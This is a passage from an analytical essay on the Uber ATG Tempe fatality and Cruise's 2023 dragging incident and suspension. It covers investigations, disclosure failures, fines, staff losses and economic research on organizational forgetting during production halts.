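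The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed ATG for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of effective measures against complacency, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". ATG had no safety plan and no manager working only on the safety of its road tests, so its head of operations did that job as well.

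After the crash, ATG kept Volvo's braking system on, removed the one-second delay, and added a camera that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB found that these changes reduced the risk or began to address the problems. It recommended that ATG finish building a full safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. ATG expected to do so by 2024, but Uber sold ATG more than three years before then.

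### The drivers went first

Most of the people Uber dismissed during the halt had spent their shifts in the cars. Uber's Tempe site had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, and Uber dismissed the site's employees on June 1, 2018.

Several of these drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crosswalks. ATG even trained drivers for this, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and its cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times. Drivers could pass on what they saw by flagging odd behavior on a tablet or in a meeting with a supervisor after each shift. But ATG had not built its software to expect that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It had failed to use this knowledge before the halt, when everyone who had it still worked there.

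ATG probably lost other observations of this kind through the dismissals, although nobody has shown which ones. The NTSB saved some by interviewing drivers. Others stayed in the company's video and logs, and some drivers moved into the new posts after at least 30 hours of extra training. Grounding the cars did not force Uber to dismiss anyone. It could have kept more drivers on test tracks or asked them to help engineers review old footage, though this would have cost more with every month of the halt.

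The engineers seem to have fared better. ATG had roughly 1,200 employees when Uber sold it, more than at the time of the crash, even though the Tempe workforce had gone. Headcount can't show whether the same people stayed, but ATG could clearly still hire. It also gained skills it had lacked by creating a separate safety department and recruiting people with long experience of safety management, including in aviation.

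Much of ATG's expertise stayed in the industry after the sale, but the people who had it no longer all worked in one organization. Aurora grew from about 600 employees before the deal to about 1,600 by mid-2021, so a large part of ATG probably moved there. Nat Beuse, the head of safety, went to Aurora, but Eric Meyhofer, who had run ATG, did not. The chief scientist, Raquel Urtasun, founded a rival company, Waabi, and Zych, who had worked with the investigators, stayed at Uber. Someone who wanted to ask why ATG had designed its software as it did in 2018 might have had to contact four companies.

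### What reached other developers

After the crash, Toyota and Nvidia paused their tests on public roads, while Waymo and Cruise kept testing. Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers. NuTonomy paused in Boston at the city's request and resumed after officials reviewed its safety procedures.

The companies that paused could not have known the cause at the time. The NTSB published a short preliminary report in May 2018, but the full explanation, including the discarded positions, came out only in November 2019. Rivals therefore had to wait 20 months after the crash for a precise description of the flaw to look for in their own software. The early pauses gave companies time to check how they supervised drivers, but there is little public evidence of what they changed.

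Pennsylvania acted sooner. Members of a state task force told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced the testing guidance they issued in July 2018. For tests above 25 miles per hour, it called for a second employee in the car or extra training for a lone driver. Compliance was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state obtained permits and used two people. The guidance was not the only reason, because some companies already used two people, including Cruise (Fortune, 2019).

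Arizona had still not changed its rules when the NTSB finished its investigation. The governor's suspension applied only to Uber and did not make other companies' testing safer, because they could still test exactly as Uber had on the night Herzberg died.

Uber also published its own safety report, which it sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in November 2018. Federal policy encouraged such reports but did not require them. In July 2019 Uber released a framework for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The framework broke the overall claim of safety into smaller claims that a developer would have to support. Rivals could use it as a checklist, but it did not include evidence showing how well ATG's own cars met the claims.

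Safety engineers disagreed about the value of Uber's Safety Case Framework. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a post to a specialist mailing list, Martin (2019) credited Uber with challenging other developers to be equally open, "without a regulator making them". Another contributor, Martyn, asked why Uber had not started from the established methods of companies such as Airbus and Siemens. Both points seem fair. Uber also had a commercial motive, which Zych acknowledged when he said the company had to "earn back the trust", as Quartz reported. That motive might have been much weaker if a regulator had closed the program permanently in 2018.

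Uber took part in work on standards, but there is no documentation that its framework changed the text of UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating driverless vehicles. Both are built around a safety case, but the safety-testing organization UL and the company Edge Case Research already had the standard in the approval process in 2019. The idea of a safety case is also much older. Lieu (2021), in a presentation for Aurora, listed earlier uses in several industries, starting with a 1990 recommendation after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster.

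A link to Aurora is much easier to trace. At a government workshop in June 2019, ATG's Steve Kenner presented five safety principles for its vehicles: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy (Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*). After buying ATG, Aurora published its own Safety Case Framework in 2021 and organized it around the same five principles. At least this part of what ATG wrote down during and after the halt survived the sale.

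Some of the original documents are more secure than others. The NTSB's public file, compiled to explain the crash, lists the 2018 safety report and the outside review of ATG's safety culture among its attachments, so copies exist that don't depend on Uber. The 2019 framework is not on that list. Uber published it on a website for a unit it no longer owns, so readers may have to rely on copies that other people saved.

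### A warning from inside, and a prosecution

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to senior colleagues, including Meyhofer and the vice president of software, along with several lawyers and other executives (Gizmodo Australia). Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that the company "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles" (SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018)). He complained that some accidents had not been investigated promptly, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk (Smart Cities Dive). He also proposed putting a second person back in each car (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018)). ATG had removed that person about five months before the crash.

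Miller was right on the main points. He wrote that the unit needed to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018), and the NTSB reached much the same conclusion 20 months later. He was about to leave for another job, which may have made it easier to be blunt, although he may simply have wanted to record what he had seen. Managers had only five days to act on his email before the crash, but they could have grounded the cars in an afternoon, as they did after the death. ATG put the second person back in the car only when it restarted testing in December.

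The public learned of the email because the news site The Information obtained and published it shortly before that restart. Uber responded that its team was focused on returning to the road safely (MyJoyOnline). The NTSB's final report does not mention the email or explain why its figures seem to conflict with Miller's. ATG's records listed 37 crashes and other incidents from September 2016 until the Tempe crash, or about two a month. Miller's claim implies around 14 damaged cars in February 2018 alone. Both could be correct, because ATG's figure covered only cars that were driving themselves and Miller may have counted damage while people were driving.

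A civil trial might have produced public testimony from Uber's managers, but the company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter before the end of March 2018, on terms it did not disclose. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

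The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. Using a phone while driving broke a company rule she had learned in training. Reason's just culture would probably not excuse this, because the choice was deliberate and she was there to protect other people.

Neil Johnston's substitution test, which is whether a comparable colleague would have done the same, makes it harder to judge how much the driver was to blame. She had already completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone rule, even though managers rarely checked the video. It dismissed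 nine and retrained nine. Streaming a whole show may have been unusual, but phone use was a known problem, and ATG removed the second person from the car while it was still catching drivers using their phones. Punishing the driver was compatible with a just culture, but punishing only her is much harder to defend, because her managers had made choices that left pedestrians dependent on one person's attention.

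The case does not show what happens to staff who report honestly. The driver told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use, and streaming records that the police had obtained contradicted her account of the phone. Fear of prosecution, shock or poor memory may explain what she said. The streaming records and the car's camera provided more damaging evidence than her statements, so a promise to protect what she told the NTSB would have done little to shield her from a charge.

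Other test drivers could have learned from the driver's conviction not to watch television at work, as prosecutors would want. They could also have learned to call a lawyer before talking to an investigator after a crash, because the company may win praise for cooperating while the driver is prosecuted. After the Tempe crash, ATG gave every employee a way to report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. The NTSB gave no figures on how many did so, and it finished its report before prosecutors charged the driver, so it could not have detected any effect of the prosecution on her former colleagues.

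## What Cruise's 2023 suspension revealed and what its closure cost

Uber grounded its test cars as soon as one killed someone. But Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, kept its fleet running for three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on October 2, 2023. Cruise's first briefings left several regulators unaware of the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi program in December 2024.

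Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors to establish what Cruise had told regulators. The engineering firm Exponent studied the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state's utilities commission that January. Neither firm assessed whether Cruise's cars were safe in general, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed nobody from the government. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from the same two reports. He advised readers to assume that both showed Cruise in the best possible light.

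### How the car came to drag her

At 9:29 p.m. the woman was crossing 5th Street, just south of Market Street, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

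The car stopped with the woman underneath, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent traced this second movement to two errors. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect little more than the woman's raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her and classified the crash as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after this kind of side collision, but to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The second error was in the car's map, and it kept the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise it might have driven as far as 100 feet.

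Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Koopman was more critical of the car's behavior before the impact. The car had more than doubled its speed while she was still walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Its camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not treat this as a danger. Koopman also objected to a design that let the car move after a collision before a remote operator had looked at the scene.

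To protect confidential business information, Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's report, including the software version and most of the detail on how the car behaved during and after the impact. A rival could learn the general cause from the report, but checking its own code for the same fault would have been harder than after the Tempe crash, because the NTSB had published much more about Uber's software.

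### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Contractors were the first people to know about the dragging. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. According to notes a Cruise employee took a week later, one operator saw the woman land on the hood and heard bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos and noticed blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. The photos and videos were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

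As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, none of this reached Cruise's managers that night. The remote center had reported a minor collision, and Cruise took two hours to move it to the most serious category. By midnight the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had joined other leaders in an online "war room", where they talked almost entirely about news stories that blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first but ended before the dragging. Staff played reporters a slowed-down version and told them the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.

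A 45-second video of the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody at Cruise knew, because its system alerted staff only after the rest of the car's data had uploaded, at 6:28.

Earlier, at 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked out from the remote center's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in the war room's chat, where 77 employees could read it. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the movement was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They considered correcting their public statement and decided against it. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon.

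Cruise began briefing officials that morning, including those at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects reports on crashes involving automated cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. In a planning meeting for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise still planned to play the 45-second video and wait for questions.

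| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on October 3 | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The long video, over a poor connection | An adviser reportedly noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about the woman |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The long video, which cut out before the dragging | Cruise sent the complete file at 1:40 p.m. but left the dragging out of its written report an hour later |
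| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | A video whose length the two sides dispute | Another government agency told the DMV; Cruise sent the complete file on October 13 |
| Utilities commission, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call that did not mention it | Cruise sent the complete file on October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The long video several times, with no interruptions | Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed it |
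| Reporters, all day | A clip that ended at the impact | Forbes reported it on October 6, citing a city politician |

Most of those who attended the meeting for Cruise told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the whole video for the DMV, with glitches. DMV officials remembered a video that ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed with them. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer but could not determine how much of the video had played. Nobody disputes that Cruise's team failed to tell the DMV in words that the car had dragged someone. Two interviewees had heard secondhand that a colleague left the meeting relieved that the DMV had not noticed.

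The afternoon meeting with city officials shows how much depended on the video connection. Cruise's team again volunteered nothing, but the video played properly and the officials asked the obvious question. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also seeing it for the first time, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning".

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It argued, among other things, that Cruise would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. That argument is reasonable for the video, but the written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report,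 and the deputy general counsel, who did know, approved it. The paralegal then repeated the same account in the ten-day report, which he filed without a lawyer's review. Cruise first included the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after GM pressed for it.

Luu, who wrote a long summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, thought such conduct was normal for technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the large ones. If so, Cruise may differ from other companies mainly because lawyers later read its messages.

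### An order with two grounds

Before acting, the DMV asked Cruise on October 10 for footage from all nine camera views, starting a minute before the impact. Three days later Cruise played a new video without the angles that showed the movement most clearly. DMV officials asked for the original and received it the same day. At a meeting on October 16, one official accused Cruise of misleading the department.

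The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 under two provisions. The first allows an immediate suspension when public safety requires it, and the department was concerned that Cruise's cars could not respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian. The second covers acts or omissions that make testing an unreasonable risk to the public. On October 3, Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, an omission that the DMV said had hindered its evaluation of the cars.

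The DMV did not say how much weight it gave to each ground, but its conditions for lifting the suspension suggest that it was mainly about safety. Of the eight conditions that Quinn Emanuel lists, five concern the crash and the safety of the cars, including the root cause, the repair and how Cruise had tested it. Two concern why Cruise had not shared complete data and what it had changed since. The last required Cruise to provide everything it had given NHTSA.

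The timing suggests that the withheld information influenced the decision to suspend more than the safety ground did. By October 24 the DMV had had the full video for 11 days, so it already knew what the car had done. On October 23, an official in the governor's office had told a consultant to Cruise that the DMV was angry because it believed it had not seen the whole video at the first meeting. Koopman thinks the communication failure was arguably the main reason Cruise eventually had to shut down operations. The safety ground could still have justified the suspension by itself, because the whole fleet had the same flaw.

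Cruise's engineers had seen this on the first day. At 12:40 p.m. on October 3, they asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had written a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's cars carried passengers for three more weeks with software that could have dragged someone else. If the DMV had understood the crash on October 3, it could have stopped the cars that afternoon, so Cruise's silence may have prolonged the danger.

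The order still let Cruise test in California with a safety driver. Two days after it was issued, the company paused driverless service in its other markets but planned to continue supervised driving. In mid-November it stopped supervised driving too, and did not resume until the following spring. Cruise chose that wider halt, so any resulting loss of driving experience for its engineers was not due to California's order. The DMV had already tried a partial restriction in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck.

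### Fines for what Cruise left out

Three authorities penalized Cruise in 2024.

| Authority | Sum | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June | $112,500 | Withholding the full details for 15 days |
| NHTSA, September | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of two required reports |
| U.S. Department of Justice, November | $500,000 | Giving NHTSA a false record |

Cruise had offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In a January ruling, the commission asked why the company should not pay $112,500 instead, the daily fine of $7,500 multiplied by the 15 days. Carrier Management (2024) reported that this was the maximum fine possible and that Cruise also had to start sending the commission collision reports. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), so the most detailed public account of Cruise's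 conduct is still the one that Cruise commissioned.

Besides a payment, NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to submit a plan for better crash reporting, meet with the agency every quarter, and report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise also reviewed all its earlier crash reports and found four that lacked necessary details. All four involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

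The criminal case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to certain terms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the charge was providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility for it. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove what any particular employee intended, but it is a good reason to treat the law firm's milder conclusion with caution.

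All three authorities fined Cruise for incomplete disclosure, not for how the car drove. A just culture would permit such fines. They totaled about $2.1 million. GM had lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, so the fines equaled roughly seven hours of losses. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, SFist reported. A company that considered only the fines might conclude that it could afford to withhold information. The suspension cost Cruise far more, because it took away the service that was supposed to bring in money.

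### Three stages of loss

The suspension alone destroyed little knowledge. Cruise still had its engineers, its logs and the car, which Exponent later inspected. Within nine days of the order, Cruise had announced a recall of 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The recall notice gave other developers a public description of the defect about a month after the crash. Uber's rivals waited far longer for a description of what went wrong in its crash, but the one they got was much more detailed.

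Quinn Emanuel also lost witnesses because people left Cruise while the inquiry was still under way. Vogt resigned in November, and on December 14 Cruise announced that it was cutting 24 percent of its workforce. By late January, 11 employees who had taken part in briefing regulators, directly or indirectly, had left. The firm learned only after the December layoffs about the two remote operators who had described the bumps and the pullover. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also failed to interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after losing their jobs.

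Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, but they mattered for at least one question, whether anyone told Cruise's employees about the dragging on the first night. Two people remembered hearing it discussed in the war room before or around the time of Wood's message, but could not say who had raised it. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew that night. The operators and the contractors at the scene were best placed to say whether they had passed the information on. Cruise could have kept them on the payroll until the lawyers had finished, at a trivial cost compared with that of the inquiry. The operators' accounts survive only in notes that a Cruise employee took on October 10 and 12, before the suspension.

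Cruise also had reason to remove some of the people who left. Prosecutors counted it in the company's favor that the employees responsible no longer worked there. Cruise could hire experienced replacements, too. In early 2024 it made Steve Kenner its chief safety officer. He had presented the safety principles of Uber's self-driving unit five years earlier.

During 2024 Cruise put cars back on the road with people behind the wheel, first in Phoenix and later in Dallas and Houston, and was preparing to do the same in the San Francisco Bay Area. GM gave it another $850 million in June, and in August Uber agreed to offer rides in Cruise's cars. On December 10, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides anywhere, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi program.

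GM gave commercial reasons for the closure, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the service. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that running a fleet of robotaxis was not GM's core business. GM had spent about $10 billion on Cruise by then and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

These reasons are credible. Cruise was losing billions before the crash, and other owners had quit without a comparable scandal. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora more than two years after the death in Tempe. The $850 million came eight months after the crash, which suggests that the crash had not made GM decide to leave. California had also offered Cruise a way to get its permits back.

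But the incident strengthened each of the commercial reasons. In 2023 GM was still telling investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise then spent more than a year without driverless passengers while Waymo expanded. The halt therefore caused part of the competition that GM complained about and increased the money Cruise needed to catch up. Without the incident, GM probably would not have closed Cruise in 2024, though it might well have done so a few years later because of the large sums involved.

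### What GM kept

GM planned to merge Cruise's technical staff with its own engineers working on Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. In February 2025, after GM had bought out the other shareholders, Cruise dismissed about half of its remaining employees. Kenner and the chief executive, Marc Whitten, left too. Cruise said it needed different staff because it was no longer building a taxi service. The knowledge most at risk was therefore how to run a driverless taxi service, including remote assistance, recovery of stranded cars and cooperation with firefighters. Cruise had made its most instructive mistakes in this work, but a carmaker that sells to private drivers has much less use for that knowledge.

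Some of Cruise's leaders left the robotaxi industry. Vogt co-founded a company that makes household robots, and West became chief executive of the car-rental company Hertz. Waymo, Zoox and other developers were hiring engineers, but there is no public record of how many Cruise engineers joined a rival or what they work on now.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that GM was trying to rehire former Cruise employees for a renewed push into self-driving cars, led by Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer and a co-founder of Aurora. Two months later GM announced that from 2028 it would sell a car whose driver could look away from the road. It planned to build on Cruise's technology, including its simulation tools and AI models trained on five million driverless miles. The rehiring suggests that GM lacked skills that the software and documents did not supply. It may equally show that GM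 had changed its plans and needed more engineers of any kind, and that former Cruise staff were the easiest to recruit.

GM's announcement implies that the trained models survived, but GM has not said whether it kept the original sensor recordings, the software version that ran on October 2 or the faulty map. An investigator would need all three to replay the crash. If the three-year storage period in California's current rules applied to this crash, it ended in October 2026. The deferred prosecution agreement requires Cruise to cooperate with government investigations until late 2027. This gives GM a reason to keep documents but doesn't guarantee that it has kept terabytes of sensor data.

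Some evidence was at risk from the first night. The police could have impounded the car but let Cruise take it in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Cruise then downloaded the car's data itself. Koopman found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve anything beyond that download, such as the vehicle's configuration or the communication logs. Cruise's database could show which employees had opened the incident file, but not whether they had looked at the photos of the scene.

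Regulators also lost a source of information when Cruise closed. Under an order with NHTSA, Cruise was to report regularly on its software and safety benchmarks for two years, but GM ended the robotaxi program less than three months after the agency signed the order. The order still bound Cruise's parent and successors, but there was no longer a driverless service to report on.

### What came out because of the punishment

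People who think punishment destroys knowledge could argue that Cruise was learning from its crash when regulators stopped it. Its engineers discovered the second movement within about six hours and presented a graph of it by noon. They raised the idea of grounding the fleet, interviewed the remote operators and began to establish the cause. They did all this before the suspension and without any threat from a regulator.

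Cruise's leaders rejected a proposal to ground the fleet and disbanded the crisis team within 24 hours. They also turned down a suggestion to correct what they had told reporters, and Cruise issued the recall only after the suspension. The suspension did not stop engineers from working on the fault. It probably gave them more influence over their managers, because Cruise had to show the DMV a repair to get its permits back. GM ended robotaxi development 13 months later, while California still allowed the program to test.

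The most important fact, the dragging, came out before Cruise faced any penalty. Cruise confirmed it to city officials on October 3 simply because they asked. NHTSA saw it on the video it received that afternoon and opened an investigation on October 16. By then, Forbes had reported it publicly.

The suspension did push Cruise to explain what had happened. Cruise published its first public account of the dragging on October 24, 21 minutes after the DMV emailed the suspension order, and the next day GM and Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel to investigate. When they released the firm's report in January, GM hoped that admitting failings would help return the cars to the road, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). Cruise had little choice by then, because the utilities commission had already ordered it to file the report by the end of the month. The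 report also disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024). The four amended crash reports came out of NHTSA's case. Cruise seems unlikely to have volunteered any of this while its cars were still earning fares.

A no-blame investigation might have found some of the same facts, but the two cases show that each kind of inquiry tends to look for different things. The NTSB explained Uber's software in detail but did not mention Robbie Miller's warning email in its final report. Quinn Emanuel wanted to know who had told regulators what, so it reproduced dozens of internal messages, but most of the engineering detail was redacted. Developers could therefore learn more about managers from Quinn Emanuel's inquiry than from the NTSB's, but less about software.

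Other companies may also have learned from Cruise's case to be careful about what they write down. Quinn Emanuel could reconstruct the morning of October 3 because employees had discussed it freely in chat. Wood, who posted at 3:45 a.m., is the first employee known to have told colleagues about the dragging. He is named throughout a public report that faults him and others for not telling regulators about it. An engineer at another company who reads the report might decide to speak up in the next briefing, or might decide not to put such a message in writing.

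## Whether expertise outlasts the team that built it

GM kept Cruise's software when it closed the robotaxi program, and a few months later it tried to rehire some of the people who understood it. No public measure exists of how much knowledge Cruise lost in those months. Economists have measured this kind of loss in shipyards and aircraft factories, where they can count the hours each ship or plane takes to build. Their estimates of how much knowledge a nine-month halt would destroy range from nearly all of it to none.

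### How economists measure forgetting

*Organizational forgetting* is a firm's loss of knowledge gained from production. Researchers infer it from the *learning curve*, the tendency of each unit to take less work as a firm builds more. T. P. Wright described this pattern in aircraft factories in 1936, and engineers came to expect the work per plane to fall by 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. A simple learning curve counts a plane built ten years ago as much as one built last month. If recent production predicts efficiency better than old production, the firm has probably lost some of what it once knew.

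Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) put this idea into a short formula in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*:

*Eₜ = λEₜ₋₁ + qₜ*

Here *E* is the stock of experience, *q* is the month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that the firm retains. If λ is 1, the firm loses no experience. During a halt *q* is zero, so the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month. After a nine-month halt, the firm has λ⁹ of its original experience.

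Argote and her colleagues applied the formula to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They compared each yard's monthly output with its labor, equipment and past production. They estimated λ at around 0.75, which would leave a yard with about 3 percent of its experience after a year without work.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same wartime program using original records from the National Archives. Thompson used them to account for changes in what each yard was building, because workers slow down on an unfamiliar ship even if they remember the old one perfectly. Thompson found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". César Hidalgo of the Toulouse School of Economics, writing in the Financial Times (*How economies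 forget*), puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month but does not mention Thompson's conclusion that the rate may be zero.

The third study, Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), used Lockheed's own labor figures for its L-1011 airliner from 1970 to 1984, when output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Labor per plane fell to about a sixth of its starting level by the 112th plane, as the learning curve predicts, and then rose again. Forgetting during the years of low output could explain the rise. But a company having trouble building planes may also choose to build fewer, which would make low output look like the cause of the trouble. To avoid this problem, Benkard relied on changes in output caused by outside events, such as shifts in oil prices and world GDP. He estimated λ at 0.96, so Lockheed would keep about 61 percent of its experience over a year.

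At these rates, a halt as long as Uber's in 2018 would have very different effects.

| Estimate | Monthly λ | Experience left after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 0.75 | 8% |
| Thompson, faster rate given in the Financial Times | 0.94 | 57% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 69% |
| Thompson, slower rate given in the Financial Times | 0.97 | 76% |
| Thompson, if forgetting is zero | 1.00 | 100% |

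The lowest figure deserves the least weight, because Thompson had better records of the same program and found far less forgetting. The L-1011 figure is less alarming than it looks. In Benkard's model, a firm that had lost 31 percent of its experience would need about 26 percent more labor to build its next plane, which would be expensive, but it would start to regain its experience as soon as work resumed.

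Even the L-1011 figure may be too pessimistic. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study of strikes at the aircraft makers Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at McDonnell Douglas. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. The three also found that parts shortages could explain much of what looked like forgetting. Airlines with grounded planes sometimes demanded replacement parts, and the factory had to pull them out of unfinished aircraft. Their case is stronger for McDonnell Douglas than for the L-1011, because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

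In a strike, as in a short regulatory halt, the managers stay and everyone expects production to resume, even though the assembly workers leave. Kleiner and his colleagues thought so little knowledge disappeared because supervisors did the strikers' jobs in the meantime. Their result suggests that a company can keep most of its knowledge through a suspension of a few months if it keeps its senior engineers. It doesn't show that knowledge would survive a closure, in which the supervisors leave too.

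How much knowledge a company loses also depends on how it handles layoffs and reassignments. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers take the jobs of junior ones during layoffs and required the company to fill openings from within. One opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn, so Lockheed could lose experience even while many of its experienced people still worked there. An AI company risks a similar loss when it moves engineers from a halted system to other projects. Benkard suggests that a firm might lose less knowledge if it kept workers on even when they had too little to do, or planned how to rehire those it laid off.

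Ambulance records identify the paramedic who treated each patient, so unlike factory data, they can show how much of the loss comes from people leaving and how much from people forgetting. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) studied ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005 and found that staff turnover caused twice as much forgetting as the fading of individual skills. If the same ratio held at an AI company, persuading people to stay would prevent about two-thirds of the loss, even if they had little to do, but their skills would still fade. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), a laboratory experiment with breaks of up to 114 days, found that how much people forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away.

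### Building quickly and knowing what fails

All the shipyard and aircraft estimates measure how efficiently a firm produces something. An incident investigator needs to know how a system fails, and a team can be good at one and bad at the other. Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest wartime yards, in a draft of a separate paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*. Output per worker rose substantially, but so did the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Thompson made weaker claims in the published version. Still, hours per ship alone would suggest that the yard was learning while it may have been building worse ships.

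Measures of efficiency can also exaggerate what a team has forgotten. Researchers usually judge individual skill by speed or accuracy, and speed tends to fade faster, according to work that David and Brachet cite. Forgetting is worst for tasks that follow a fixed sequence, such as a protocol. An engineer who returns to a braking system after nine months may need a week to find the right files but still remember why the team distrusted one of the sensors.

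Organizational forgetting can affect quality as well as speed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (2015) covers 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, where forgetting eroded gains in quality. However, a defective car part is very different from a rare failure in driving software.

Rocket launches are a closer comparison than factories. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that they forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. This suggests that a factory's rate of forgetting may overstate how quickly engineers forget a serious incident.

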